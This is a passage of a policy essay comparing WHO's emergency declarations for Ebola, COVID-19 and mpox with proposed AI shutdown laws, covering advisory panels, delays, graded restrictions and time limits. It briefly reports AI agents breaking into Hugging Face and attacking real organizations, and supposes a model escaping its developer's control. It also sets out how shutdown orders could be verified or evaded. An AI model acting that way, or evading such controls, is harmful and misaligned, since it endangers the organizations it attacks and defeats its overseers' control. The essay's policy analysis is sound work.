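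WHO's report did not include the nine-to-six count, which became public because Helen Branswell, a reporter for STAT News, asked Tedros for it. Africa's public health agency has disclosed less about its own mpox emergency of 2024. Fifteen of its 20 advisers took part, but *From PHEIC to PHECs* notes that the agency has not said whether they voted or how they weighed their criteria, which included political considerations. An AI law should specify how a panel reaches a view, what a split means and when the count becomes public.

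### Three rules for advice

If expert advice isn't binding, the declarer can act as fast as the facts require. WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee 2024* shows that Tedros declared a second mpox emergency on 14 August 2024, the day its committee first met, and issued recommendations five days later. One person is accountable in principle, but in practice that person can cite the experts for cover, as Chan did in 2009 when nobody could question them. A declarer who ignores the experts may never have to explain why.

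An American drug decision shows how this can happen even without secrecy. In 1999 advisers to the Food and Drug Administration voted 13 to 4 against approving the flu drug zanamivir, because it seemed to do little for patients already taking ordinary remedies such as paracetamol. The agency's managers approved it anyway. Michael Elashoff, the statistician on the case, told Cohen and Carter that the managers would feel better with something on the market in case of a pandemic, and that this "wasn't a scientific decision". The decision may still have been reasonable, but the public learned of this motive a decade later, from a former employee.

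A duty to answer the advice in writing would put such reasons on record when they matter. The declarer would have to publish what the experts recommended and explain any departure from it. American transport law already works roughly this way. When the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, sends the Secretary of Transportation a recommendation, the Secretary has 90 days to reply in writing and must give reasons for refusing. Ninety days would be far too long for an AI emergency, but the declarer could issue the order first and publish the answer within, say, three days. This would cause almost no delay, and it would assign blame fairly because everyone could see what the experts advised and how the declarer responded.

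The drawback of publishing the experts' disagreements is that it helps the developer's lawyers. If six of fifteen experts want a halt and nine do not, the company will quote the nine in court. An official who foresees this may appoint agreeable experts or avoid asking for advice, so the law should fix the panel's membership before any emergency and require the official to consult the panel. The official may also have to keep some reasons for the declaration secret, for instance if they describe how to get a model to design a weapon, but a court can read those in private.

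Binding advice would in effect let the panel decide whether to declare an emergency. Officials would have to wait for it to meet, which could take days if its members are part-time experts in several countries. Conflicts of interest would also matter more, because one compromised vote might decide the case. Members would share the blame too widely for anyone to hold one of them to account, and voters cannot remove them. If the majority's advice had bound Tedros in July 2022, he could not have declared an emergency. If the law had bound him only when the panel reached consensus, it would have needed a default for when the panel could not agree. If that default were to issue no order, a few holdouts could block an order against a dangerous model.

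Requiring the declarer to answer the panel's advice in writing is the best of the three options for a first order. The requirement should also apply when the panel wants a halt and the declarer refuses, because a failure to act usually leaves no document to challenge. Binding advice makes more sense later, for example when officials want to extend an order and the panel has time to study the model.

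### Who could advise on an AI system

Under Article 90 of the EU's AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the European Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but it need not, and the article does not require it to explain a decision to do nothing.

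The EU panel can only advise, but it can do so without an invitation, so the Commission cannot avoid bad news by not asking. This is a large improvement on WHO's system, in which an Emergency Committee gives its views at the Director-General's request, according to the rules reproduced by PAHO (2023), WHO's regional office for the Americas. The panel is weaker on evidence because it cannot demand documents from a developer itself and must ask the Commission to do so. It would be considerably more useful in an emergency if the Commission had to answer each alert in writing within a few days.

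Government testing institutes have their own staff and can run tests at short notice. UK AISI is funded by the state, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But it relies largely on developers agreeing to share their models, and it belongs to a government department that also wants AI companies to invest in Britain. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department, so under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary of Commerce would be taking advice from subordinates. An institute can also have a stake in an incident. UK AISI was running the July 2026 hacking exercise in which agents attacked real organizations, so it would have been a poor choice as the only adviser on whether to halt the models involved.

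California is relying on private bodies, the independent verification organizations that it will certify under Senate Bill 813. These organizations could already be familiar with a model when an emergency begins, whereas an outside panel would have to learn about it during the emergency. The quality of their advice will depend on how independent they are, and the state's certification criteria will have to define that independence.

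### Independence when everyone knows everyone

Few people understand frontier models well enough to give this advice, and many of them work for the developers, have done so in the past or soon will. One example is the November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, by Ziosi and twelve co-authors, which concludes that the state must strengthen its evaluation ecosystem. According to its notes on contributors, one author has since moved to Anthropic, one adviser is now at OpenAI, and another author works at the state office that receives companies' incident reports. Nothing suggests that these connections affected the report, but a government that excluded everyone with such connections would have trouble filling a panel.

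WHO had the same difficulty in 2009. Cohen and Carter found only about 15 influenza specialists on its roster of roughly 160 experts. Karl Nicholson, a flu researcher who had worked for drug companies, told them that people with conflicts of interest have some of the most relevant knowledge, and that excluding them could deprive decision-makers of important new information. Barbara Mintzes, who studies drug promotion, wanted officials to be free to consult such experts but not to seat them on a committee. Her approach suits AI well. A developer's engineers know more about their model than anyone else and should have to answer the panel's questions, but they should not help write its advice.

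Disclosure alone is a weaker remedy. Fineberg told the BMJ that disclosure may be enough for a journal article but not for someone whose expert judgment influences policy. An adviser who owns shares in a developer could lose much of their wealth in a halt, and disclosing the shares does not remove the incentive to oppose one.

Evaluators paid by developers have a more direct conflict of interest, but the case for allowing them is stronger than it looks. Testing a frontier model takes specialists, and governments struggle to match what AI companies pay them. Charging the developer puts the cost on the business that creates the risk. Regular fees also support a permanent staff who can start work the same day, which volunteers rarely can. Unpaid advisers may have conflicts too. The H1N1 committee members volunteered for WHO, and the payments that caused trouble all came from other sources.

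The case against letting developers pay their evaluators is that evaluators want repeat business. Anthropic's draft bill would forbid a fee that depends on the result, but an evaluator who finds a serious danger may still worry that the developer will hire someone else next year. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. Auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the economists assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories cut their pollution.

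California could copy most of this by collecting the fees itself and choosing which organization tests which model. Rechecking results would be harder, because two competent laboratories can disagree about whether a model is dangerous, whereas anyone with the right instrument can measure a chimney again. Common standards would help. In a September 2026 letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), 20 organizations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, urged Senate leaders to make independent audits mandatory and have the government set the safety standards. If the government also specified the minimum tests, evaluators would have less room to compete by offering easier ones. The letter does not address who should pay.

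Even evaluators with no financial worries need access to the model, and so far the developer usually decides who gets it. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in showed that this can make evaluators more cautious about what they publish. A legal right of access would fix that problem, but paying evaluators from a pool would not. The EU AI Act partly provides such a right by letting the Commission appoint outside experts, including members of the scientific panel, to evaluate a model and demand access for them. California's certification rules could require similar access, and could also require evaluators to report a grave danger to the state at the same time as to the developer.

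## Why declarations come late

WHO has declared some emergencies within days of learning about an outbreak and others only after many months, when hundreds or thousands of people had died. Missing evidence explains only part of the difference. In the best-documented case, WHO's own staff had proposed a declaration two months before the Director-General made one.

### West Africa, 2014

*Ebola Virus Disease in West Africa* (WHO Ebola Response Team, 2014) traced the epidemic's first cases to Guinea in December 2013. WHO received official notice on 23 March 2014 and declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) 138 days later. The counts below are WHO's running totals, which include suspected cases.

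| Date in 2014 | Cases | Deaths | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March | 49 | 29 | WHO announces the outbreak |
| Early April | About 130 | More than 80 | A WHO spokesman says it is no different from earlier outbreaks |
| 4 June | More than 420 | More than 220 | Headquarters hears that senior staff in Africa have proposed declaring an emergency |
| 21 June | About 530 | More than 330 | Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical aid agency, says the epidemic is out of control |
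| 30 July | About 1,440 | More than 800 | MSF's president urges Margaret Chan, the Director-General, to declare |
| 8 August | About 1,780 | About 960 | Chan declares a PHEIC |

In March 2015, the Associated Press published an investigation based on internal WHO emails and memos from these months. CBS News carries it in full as *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show*. Sylvie Briand, who ran WHO's epidemic diseases department, answered the June proposal within a day. She thought a declaration would not help control the disease and might harm the countries involved.

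On 10 June Briand and several colleagues warned Chan in a memo that Ebola might soon reach Mali, Ivory Coast and Guinea-Bissau. The risk of spread across borders is central to the legal test for an emergency, but the same memo advised against declaring one, or even convening a committee to discuss it, because this "could be seen as a hostile act".

WHO denied that politics had played any role, but its spokesperson would not answer detailed questions about the delay, according to BuzzFeed News' *WHO: Politics Did Not Affect Decision*. That denial is hard to reconcile with the memo. Bruce Aylward, WHO's top Ebola official, defended the delay more persuasively by arguing that declarations tend to bring travel restrictions rather than help. But neighboring countries restricted travel that summer anyway, and the largest offers of help, including up to 3,000 American troops, came after the declaration.

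### What the wait cost

If cases double every d days, a wait of t days multiplies them by 2^(t/d). MSF's warning came 48 days before the declaration. With a doubling time of 24 days, the wait multiplied cases by 2^(48/24) = 4.

The 24-day doubling time is roughly the Response Team's estimate for Liberia (23.6 days). The team estimated 15.7 days for Guinea, which gives about eight times as many cases, and 30.2 days for Sierra Leone, which gives about three times as many. These estimates use data from 28 July to 7 September, mostly after the declaration. Estimates for single countries are also uncertain. *Managing emerging transnational public health security threats* gives 30 to 40 days for Guinea at the epidemic's peak, about twice the team's estimate.

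WHO's own totals, which are a more direct check, rose from about 530 to about 1,780 over the 48 days. That is a factor of 3.4, so "roughly four times" is slightly high but about right.

The formula measures how much larger the problem had become by the time of the declaration. It does not measure how many lives an earlier declaration would have saved, because a declaration does not stop a virus from spreading. More than a month after this declaration, the three worst-hit countries were still reporting hundreds of new cases a week, and the final toll passed 28,600 cases and 11,300 deaths. But the same doctors and beds would have served a much larger share of patients in June, when there were fewer than a third as many.

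### Congo, 2018 to 2019

Four years later WHO had no trouble convening a committee. It convened one four times, and the first three meetings ended without a declaration.

| Date | Cases | Deaths | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2018 | About 26 | 20 | Congo announces the outbreak |
| 17 October 2018 | 216 | 139 | Committee advises against a declaration |
| 12 April 2019 | About 1,200 | About 760 | Committee advises against |
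| 14 June 2019 | About 2,100 | About 1,400 | Committee advises against, days after cases reach Uganda |
| 17 July 2019 | About 2,500 | About 1,670 | Committee advises in favor, and Tedros declares a PHEIC |

Among the Ebola outbreaks compared in Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026), one in Congo had the longest wait between detection and declaration. After a June meeting, its acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, told reporters that a declaration would bring little benefit and could do a lot of harm, because other countries might close their borders and damage Congo's economy.

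The first half of that argument was reasonable. WHO already had a large team in the region and an effective vaccine, neither of which West Africa had in June 2014. But the response was badly short of money, and the World Bank announced up to $300 million for it a week after the declaration.

Cases were doubling only about every 90 days by then, so the total roughly doubled in the 96 days between the April refusal and the declaration. In 2014 WHO waited half as long, and cases grew considerably more. A deadline for deciding should therefore depend on how fast the harm is growing, rather than being a fixed number of days in a statute.

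### COVID-19

| Date | Confirmed cases | Deaths | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | 27 | 0 | Wuhan reports a cluster of pneumonia |
| 23 January 2020 | About 580 | 17 | Committee ends its first meeting divided |
| 30 January 2020 | About 7,800 | 170 | Committee agrees, and Tedros declares a PHEIC |
| 11 March 2020 | About 118,000 | About 4,300 | Tedros calls the outbreak a pandemic |
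| 25 March 2020 | 436,518 | 19,645 | The disease has reached 198 countries |

The last row comes from Jee (2020), *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak*, a first-hand account by one of the committee's 15 members. Jee attributes the January delay to a requirement that members reach consensus before a declaration. The IHR contain no such requirement, and Tedros declared mpox an emergency without consensus two years later, but in 2020 at least one of his advisers believed that disagreement ruled out a declaration.

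In January 2020, the WHO's director-general waited a week before declaring COVID-19 an international emergency. Confirmed cases rose more than thirteenfold in that week, partly because Chinese laboratories were working through a backlog of samples. The committee advising him reached agreement once the virus had spread between people outside China.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the pandemic at the request of WHO's member states, concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared the emergency at the first meeting. The panel thought the IHR constrained WHO, and wanted WHO to be able to publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval. It criticized governments at least as strongly, because most of them had a clear warning on 30 January and spent February waiting to see what would happen.

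So it is doubtful that a declaration one week earlier would have changed much. The United States declared an emergency on 31 January and still lacked enough working tests a month later. South Korea, with the same warning, built up mass testing and drive-through sampling. *Epidemic Failure* reports that several politicians later admitted they could never have imagined the situation of early 2020, so an earlier warning would probably have done little to prepare them.

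### What holds officials back

In a 2018 study, Steven Hoffman and Sarah Silverberg measured delays in the global response to H1N1, Ebola in West Africa and Zika. They found that slow political mobilization caused almost twice as much delay as weak surveillance, according to York University's summary. Neither severity nor geographic spread explained the speed of the response. H1N1 was the mildest of the three but drew the fastest response, and it had affected three countries when WHO declared an emergency, compared with 21 for Zika.

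In all three cases, WHO acted within days of the first infections among US citizens, and Hoffman and Silverberg think such infections may be necessary for it to act. Three cases are too few to establish that, and WHO declared the 2019 Ebola emergency although no American had caught the disease. Hoffman and Silverberg's main finding is more convincing because it fits the 2014 emails, which show that people had the evidence and hesitated.

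Fear of economic harm is the best documented reason for hesitating. Briand told the Associated Press that a declaration was "sort of a death warrant" for a developing country. Guinea's health ministry shared only confirmed cases and deaths, and a WHO Ebola expert in the country believed it did so to reassure foreigners in the mining industry. WHO officials also worried about interfering with the pilgrimage to Mecca.

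Deference to the affected state can also delay a declaration. WHO works in a country at its government's invitation, so it has reason to avoid contradicting that government. Oyewale Tomori, a former WHO staff member who sat on the Ebola committee, said the agency tended to reward people who deferred to local authorities. MSF's head of mission in Guinea complained that WHO kept contradicting his warnings, which pleased a government that did not want to frighten investors.

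Officials also misread the legal test. *Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies* argues that, in practice, they gave more weight to the current number of cases than to whether a country needed outside help. The current number is a poor guide when cases are doubling. The 530 Ebola cases of late June 2014 looked manageable, but the same epidemic had reached 1,780 cases by early August.

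*Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses* says the outbreak met the legal test in March 2014. That seems right, because two days after WHO announced the outbreak, an internal memo recorded deaths among health workers and reports of infections in Liberia and Sierra Leone.

Having only one level of alarm makes each of these pressures worse. In January 2020, the divided committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level, and graded alerts remain the obvious remedy.

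Officials had another fair reason for caution: critics had accused WHO of overreacting when it quickly declared H1N1 an emergency in 2009. *Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses* links that experience to WHO's hesitation in 2014. The published emails give other reasons, so the link is plausible but unproven. Even so, any rule that produces earlier declarations will also produce more that look foolish afterwards.

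### A fast declaration after a late discovery

In May 2026 WHO avoided nearly all of these mistakes. Tedros declared the Bundibugyo Ebola emergency two days after laboratories confirmed the outbreak, without waiting for a committee. Xinhua's *WHO warns Ebola outbreak in DR Congo remains concerning* (2026) reports that Congo had recorded 11,114 confirmed cases and 5,433 deaths by 10 November. Deaths had passed 6,000 by the end of the month, according to the headline of Euronews' *Ebola outbreak kills more than 6,000 in DR Congo* (2026).

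The delay had come earlier, in detecting the virus. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a laboratory tested the first samples on 30 April with the machine that most of Congo's Ebola surveillance depends on. The machine could not detect this species of the virus, so those samples tested negative, as did more a couple of weeks later. WHO heard about a suspected outbreak on 5 May but did not get confirmation until 15 May.

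American health officials estimate that the first infection occurred around 1 April, though it may have been earlier. By that estimate, the virus spread for about 44 days before anyone confirmed it, and the declaration came two days later. Declaring an emergency as soon as the virus was confirmed would have saved only those two days. Tedros said in August that the epidemic "had a big head start", according to Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak remains global health emergency as cases surge* (2026).

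War also did a lot of damage. By November, WHO had verified 81 attacks on healthcare, and one massacre disrupted the monitoring of more than 1,000 people who had been in contact with patients.

Uganda faced the same virus under the same declaration and had found no new cases since 16 July, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). It had far fewer cases, most of them in people who had caught the disease in Congo. It also detected its outbreak in six days, reported it within one and completed its early response in two. That met the "7-1-7" target in the 7-1-7 Alliance's *Why 7-1-7* (2023), which allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one to notify the authorities and seven to respond. The target has no deadline for a declaration, and Uganda's record suggests that detection and response matter more than declaration.

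Helen Clark, who co-chairs the Independent Panel, said in October that once someone declares an emergency, "we're already acting too late for so many people". *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A ‘Signal Of Failure’* (Cullinan, 2026) reports the panel's finding that the warning signs of the second mpox emergency were visible in 2023, a year before WHO declared it.

### Which causes would return with AI

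Late notification would be the worst reason for a late declaration. A developer cannot report a failure that its monitoring tools miss or its staff explain away, just as Congo's government could not report a virus that its machines could not detect. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff explained away a failure when they traced an alert to a hacking test and let the run continue. In both cases a reassuring first answer caused weeks of delay, which strengthens the case for requiring developers to report a short list of events before they have explained them.

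Wasil and colleagues suggest ways a government agency could learn of trouble without waiting for the company's report. It could interview developers' employees regularly, staff a hotline with people trained to recognize an AI emergency, and station inspectors inside the companies, as nuclear regulators do at power plants. An inspector at OpenAI in June would have had no stake in finishing the test and would have known which official to call, but might still have accepted the same explanation as everyone else.

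Fear of economic harm would probably be stronger for AI than in public health, because an emergency order takes a product away from its owner. The developer can estimate that loss the same day, before anyone can identify the people a delay would harm. Officials would defer here too, because they often depend on developers for access to models and for their departments' software.

The legal test has been misread as requiring deaths or damage first, and the part of the AI Kill Switch Act that applies only after such harm would write that mistake into law.

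There would be much less time to declare an AI emergency. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI agents are taking over computers and the number doubles every six hours. If a company takes a full 24 hours to report this and a committee takes another 48 hours to assemble, the number doubles twelve times, growing to about 4,000 times its original size. If it doubles once a day, it grows eightfold in the same 72 hours. Real incidents would run into limits such as available computing power, and many AI harms would not grow like an epidemic. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July took about two days, so a committee called when the attack began might have met just as it ended.

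### Making someone decide

In June 2014, Chan's advisers at WHO preferred not to raise the question of declaring an emergency, and no rule required her to answer it, so nobody formally refused. A deadline would prevent officials from leaving the question unanswered. The declarer could have 24 hours after a serious report arrives to issue an order or refuse in writing, with reasons and a review date. A rushed official may refuse simply because the evidence is thin, so the review date matters as much as the deadline, and it should come sooner when the harm is growing faster.

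Automatic convening would address the fear of giving offense. If the law required an expert panel to meet whenever a developer reported a listed event, calling a meeting would not imply an accusation. The panel can also meet quickly. WHO's first Emergency Committee met by teleconference within 48 hours of the decision to convene it, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*. In a fast-moving AI incident, even 48 hours is too long to wait before issuing the first order, so the panel should review the order after it takes effect.

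Neither rule would have helped much in Congo, where the committee met and declined to declare an emergency. A better rule there would be to reconsider any refusal each time the harm doubles. After the October 2018 refusal, at 216 cases, this rule would have required new meetings around the end of November and the end of February. The committee waited until April, when cases had passed 1,200. For AI, the measure of harm could be the number of affected systems or of successful attacks.

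All of this requires people already at work when a report comes in. WHO's outbreak department shrank by about 20% in 2013, and at a meeting on 2 June 2014 one of its scientists described the agency as "overwhelmed with outbreaks". The review of the 2009 pandemic had proposed a $100 million crisis fund and an emergency health workforce, but governments did not create them in time for Ebola. *The Ebola outbreak, 2013–2016* notes that many of the lessons drawn afterwards matched those from an outbreak in the Congolese city of Kikwit 20 years earlier.

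WHO now has a contingency fund, and Tedros approved $3.9 million from it within days of the May 2026 declaration. Wasil and colleagues propose the equivalent for AI, a permanent emergency response unit that holds regular drills. Legislators will find it hard to keep funding such a unit through quiet years, but part-time advisers who first meet during an emergency will spend the first hours learning how the model works.

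## What a declaration sets in motion and how long it lasts

How readily an official declares an emergency depends partly on what the declaration will set off. A PHEIC leads mainly to advice that governments may ignore, such as a recommendation to screen travelers leaving an affected area. A section 319 determination in the United States mostly loosens rules and frees up money. The Health Secretary can spend from an emergency fund, if Congress has funded it, and can speed up grants and drop some paperwork. If the president has also declared an emergency or disaster, the Secretary can waive certain Medicare and Medicaid rules, for instance to let hospitals treat patients at temporary sites. Under the pending AI bills, a declaration would have a much more serious consequence, an order that can take a product away from everyone who uses it.

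Officials are slower to declare an emergency when the declaration has heavier effects. Heavier effects raise C in the formula p × L × r > C, so harm must be more probable to justify acting. Officials are also easier to blame for a mistaken shutdown than for waiting.

But light legal effects do not guarantee quick declarations. In 2014, WHO hesitated to declare Ebola a public health emergency of international concern because its officials expected other governments to respond with travel bans, even though the declaration forces nobody to do anything. Whoever declares an AI emergency would have more control, since the order itself would specify what has to stop. They could not control how investors and customers react, even to a mild order. Still, offering milder orders should do more to reduce reluctance to declare an AI emergency than a milder alert would at WHO.

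### The argument over a yellow light

After the West African Ebola epidemic, a review panel recommended an intermediate level of alert, but WHO's member states never endorsed it (Pavone 2022, *The COVID-19 Pandemic, the Failure of the Binary PHEIC Declaration System*). Tedros revived the idea when he declared the COVID-19 emergency, calling for a "yellow light" so that health systems could start preparing before a full international crisis (Health Policy Watch, *Laws Governing Global Health Emergencies Need Reform, Experts Say*). Later proposals ranged from a single yellow light to a flow chart with five levels.

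In 2021, a committee reviewing the IHR opposed adding an intermediate alert level, according to Devex's *Could a mid-alert system work for health emergencies?* (2021). The committee accepted that a lower alert might help governments prepare in proportion to the risk and share information without fear of travel restrictions. But it was unclear who would set the alert or what WHO would then have to do, and governments were already ignoring the existing alarm. The committee preferred that WHO publish its risk assessments more assertively, perhaps in a "World Alert and Response Notice" with guidance on how to stop an event from becoming a global crisis. Pavone doubts that such a notice would add much legally, because WHO already gives advice about outbreaks that are not PHEICs.

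*Problems with traffic light approaches to public health emergencies of international concern* (Wenham, Kavanagh and colleagues, The Lancet, 2021) makes the fullest objections to graded alerts, based on how they had worked in other fields. The US terrorism alert had five colors, spent its last five years at yellow and never reached green. The Department of Homeland Security scrapped it because the alerts were too broad to act on. The five-phase scale for food crises depends on data, so it failed to activate in Venezuela, where data were missing. In Somalia in 2011, the gradual phases made an emergency look normal, and inaction lasted until the scale reached famine. The UN's scale for humanitarian emergencies has three levels, but only the highest has a record of speeding up the response.

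From these cases, Wenham and colleagues predict that many outbreaks would get stuck at amber, with even stronger political pressure against moving to red. They also reject a regional PHEIC, because countries outside the region, which hold most of the money and supplies, might feel falsely safe. They think the real problem is that governments don't act on warnings, which adding alert levels won't fix.

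According to WHO, governments were still discussing a continuum in April 2024 from a public health alert through a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) to a pandemic. The final text left out the public health alert.

The complaint about inaction matters less for AI, because companies have to obey an order, whereas governments don't have to obey WHO. The terrorism alert failed largely because people didn't know what to do at yellow, and each step on an AI scale would be a specific instruction. The other two objections also apply to AI. Officials may leave a partial restriction in place for years because everyone has got used to it. And if each step had its own numerical threshold, they would spend the first hours of an emergency arguing about numbers they did not yet have. It would be better to let the declarer choose any step, provided they briefly explain in writing why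 a milder one would not be enough.

### A ladder of restrictions

For AI, the steps could look like this:

| Step | What it involves | Who bears the cost | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Officials say what they suspect and how users can protect themselves | Developer, through lost trust | Everything, unless users act |
| Enhanced reporting | Developer sends logs and incident reports daily and gives testers access | Developer's staff | Everything, but officials learn faster |
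| Limits on users or functions | Developer blocks some accounts, disables one capability or slows the model | People who need that function | Other routes to the same harm |
| Suspension of new access | Developer takes no new customers and launches no new products on the model | Would-be customers | Harm through existing customers |
| Full shutdown | Developer stops serving the model to anyone outside the company | All users and those who rely on them | Copies inside the company |
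| Halt to internal use | Developer stops running and training the model itself | Developer's own research | Copies held by others |

Slowing a model down can be very effective against harm that grows. In the invented case of AI agents that double the number of computers they control every six hours, the number grew about 4,000-fold in 72 hours. If the developer cuts the agents to a tenth of their speed, and the attack slows in proportion, the number doubles every 60 hours and only a little more than doubles in 72. But slowing does almost nothing about a model that can give someone a usable recipe for a pathogen in one answer.

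The AI Kill Switch Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, contains much of this ladder but doesn't ensure that companies can carry out every step. It requires companies to be able to stop a model, cut off users, and suspend particular accounts or patterns of use. The Secretary of Homeland Security need only consider requiring them to be able to slow a model's output, cut its computing power, disable a capability or move users to a backup. So the Secretary might order a company to disable one dangerous capability and learn that the company has no means of doing it.

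The halt to internal use comes last in the table because it completes a shutdown, but for an unreleased model it is often the least disruptive step, since no customer loses access. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky non-public uses of advanced models as well as public releases. Shutting down only public access would be a poor response to a model that is escaping its developer's control, because the copies most likely to escape may be the ones the developer's staff are running.

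An internal halt is also the hardest step to check, because no outside user will notice if the company cheats. To verify a slowdown in AI research, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that each AI company keep a database of all its computing work, including details such as the chips and model involved, for outsiders to audit. They concede that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but think extra measures could hold the error to about 6%. That might be good enough for a slowdown but not for a halt, because if a company has 100,000 chips, 6% is 6,000 chips, far more than it takes to run one model. Inspectors would also need to look for the particular model, for example by checking who has access to its weights.

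### California's containment protocol as a test case

California's proposal for a shutdown power would also require companies to develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their own models, according to the Governor of California. Johnson lists related recommendations that would require developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

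California would therefore have a reporting step near the bottom of the ladder, a limit on one kind of internal use, and full shutdown near the top. The governor's summary describes no other steps in between. The legislature could fill that gap by requiring the protocols to cover partial restrictions too.

Suppose a developer learns that its model can guide an amateur through breaking into a water company's control system. A good protocol would list the available steps, who can order each one, how long it takes and which customers it affects. The developer could disable the model's hacking functions for unverified accounts within an hour and report to the state the same day. If testers could still get around the block the next morning, the developer could stop taking new customers, and if that looked inadequate by evening, it could shut the model down. A state official who lost patience could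 order the company to carry out a later step of its protocol by six o'clock. The company would have demonstrated that step in advance, so it could hardly claim the step was impossible.

A rehearsal before June would have shown officials, before they wrote their letter, that Anthropic had no way to exclude only foreigners.

The plan's weak point is that the developer would write it, and might set the conditions for each step so high that it rarely had to take one. A company following an overly mild protocol could also say it had not refused to contain anything, so the state's power would not apply. The legislature could avoid this by letting the state act whenever the danger remains uncontained after a fixed number of hours, whatever the company is doing. Lawmakers can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them on what he calls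 "real shutdown authority", Johnson reports.

### What an order can reach

An order reaches furthest when companies host the model on their own servers. The developer may not be the only host, because cloud companies also offer other firms' models, so the order should bind them too. The Kill Switch Act could cover the largest of them, because its definition includes a company that operates a system built on the model, offers it to others and meets the bill's revenue threshold. Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, reads the bill as aimed at frontier developers and the first companies to build on their models, leaving out most ordinary business customers.

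A declaration is much harder to enforce against open-weight models. In TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*, the attorney Andrellos Mitchell objects that a kill switch assumes a central point of control, but people copy, modify and pass on model weights. This objection applies only to models whose weights are public.

The Kill Switch Act might not apply to the developer of an open-weight model. It covers companies that offer a model through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", which may not include posting a file for download, and a free download may bring in no revenue. The Secretary could close part of this gap through the bill's required yearly update of its definitions, which must take into account how developers make weights available.

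An order can still prevent some harm after a model's weights are released. Large models need expensive chips, so many businesses rent access to open-weight models from commercial hosts, and officials can order those hosts to stop running a model. That would work fairly well against an accident, such as a fault that makes agents delete customers' files, because most of the people running the model would want to stop anyway. It would do little against deliberate misuse, because a criminal with a private copy will keep it. For the same model, then, the share of harm that a halt would prevent (r in the formula) can be high for one danger and close to zero for another.

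When officials have a serious concern about an open-weight model, the strongest step they can take is to order the developer to delay releasing the weights. They have to do this before release, because the same order would achieve far less even a day afterward. The delay does little harm if the concern turns out to be mistaken.

An emergency order may too easily disrupt hospitals and utilities. The Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing rules about shutdown equipment, but its section on emergency orders does not repeat that requirement. A company must also notify its users, but the notice may come after the model has stopped.

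An official could stagger the shutdown, cutting off the general public immediately and giving hospitals a day to move to an earlier version. Whether that is safe depends on the danger. If criminals are misusing the model, letting a few hundred verified hospitals keep using it adds little risk. If the model is out of control, every running copy may be dangerous, and the exemption would defeat the purpose of the order. An earlier version may also have the same fault.

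Someone also has to know which hospitals depend on the model. Bhargava says that larger companies don't always know when a vendor has turned on AI functions in software they already use. A hospital could therefore lose part of its scheduling system because of an order against a model it had never heard of. Before any emergency, vendors should tell critical customers which models their products rely on, and those customers should practice working without those models.

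### The clocks

Each of these restrictions is more worrying if it can last indefinitely, so emergency laws set a period after which the power lapses unless someone extends it.

| Power | First period | Who can extend it | Check on extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO temporary recommendations | Three months | Director-General | Emergency Committee's advice, which does not bind |
| US public health emergency, section 319 | 90 days | Health Secretary | None required |
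| UK Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | 30 days | Government, by making new regulations | Parliament must approve within seven days |
| US National Emergencies Act | One year | President | Congress can end the emergency by passing a law |

The WHO time limit applies to temporary recommendations, and the PHEIC itself has no fixed end. ASIL Insights (2024), a series on international law, explains that WHO can also issue standing recommendations for managing a risk over the long term. The IHR set no time limit for these, so Tedros set the COVID-19 ones to last until 30 April 2025, nearly two years after that emergency ended. This is a sensible way to wind down an emergency, and an AI law could do the same by replacing a shutdown with a year of extra reporting.

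WHO reconsiders emergencies to some extent before renewing them. WHO's *Third meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2025) records that the mpox committee met for five hours on 25 February 2025 and advised that the emergency should continue. Tedros agreed and issued revised recommendations instead of just extending the old ones. The IHR also bar temporary recommendations from continuing past the second annual World Health Assembly after the emergency began, but WHO went on issuing them for polio for years beyond that point. No court enforces the limit, and governments that wanted the polio campaign to continue had little reason to object.

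The British time limit is the strictest of the four on paper, but nobody knows how well it works. The government did not use the Civil Contingencies Act even for COVID-19. It relied on older public health law and on a new Coronavirus Act, which had a two-year expiry date and a vote in the House of Commons every six months. A government that dislikes a strict power may use a different one, just as the Commerce Department turned to export controls in June.

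### What renewal looks like after several years

The American opioid emergency began in October 2017, and Health Secretaries from both parties renewed it every 90 days. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. did so in March 2025, more than seven years later. Annual opioid deaths rose from about 48,000 in 2017 to more than 80,000 in 2022, so it would have been hard to argue that the problem was over. But section 319 did not require anyone to show that the declaration was helping. The emergency fund contained about $57,000 at the start, and a year later the Government Accountability Office found that the government had used only three of the 17 powers the declaration made available.

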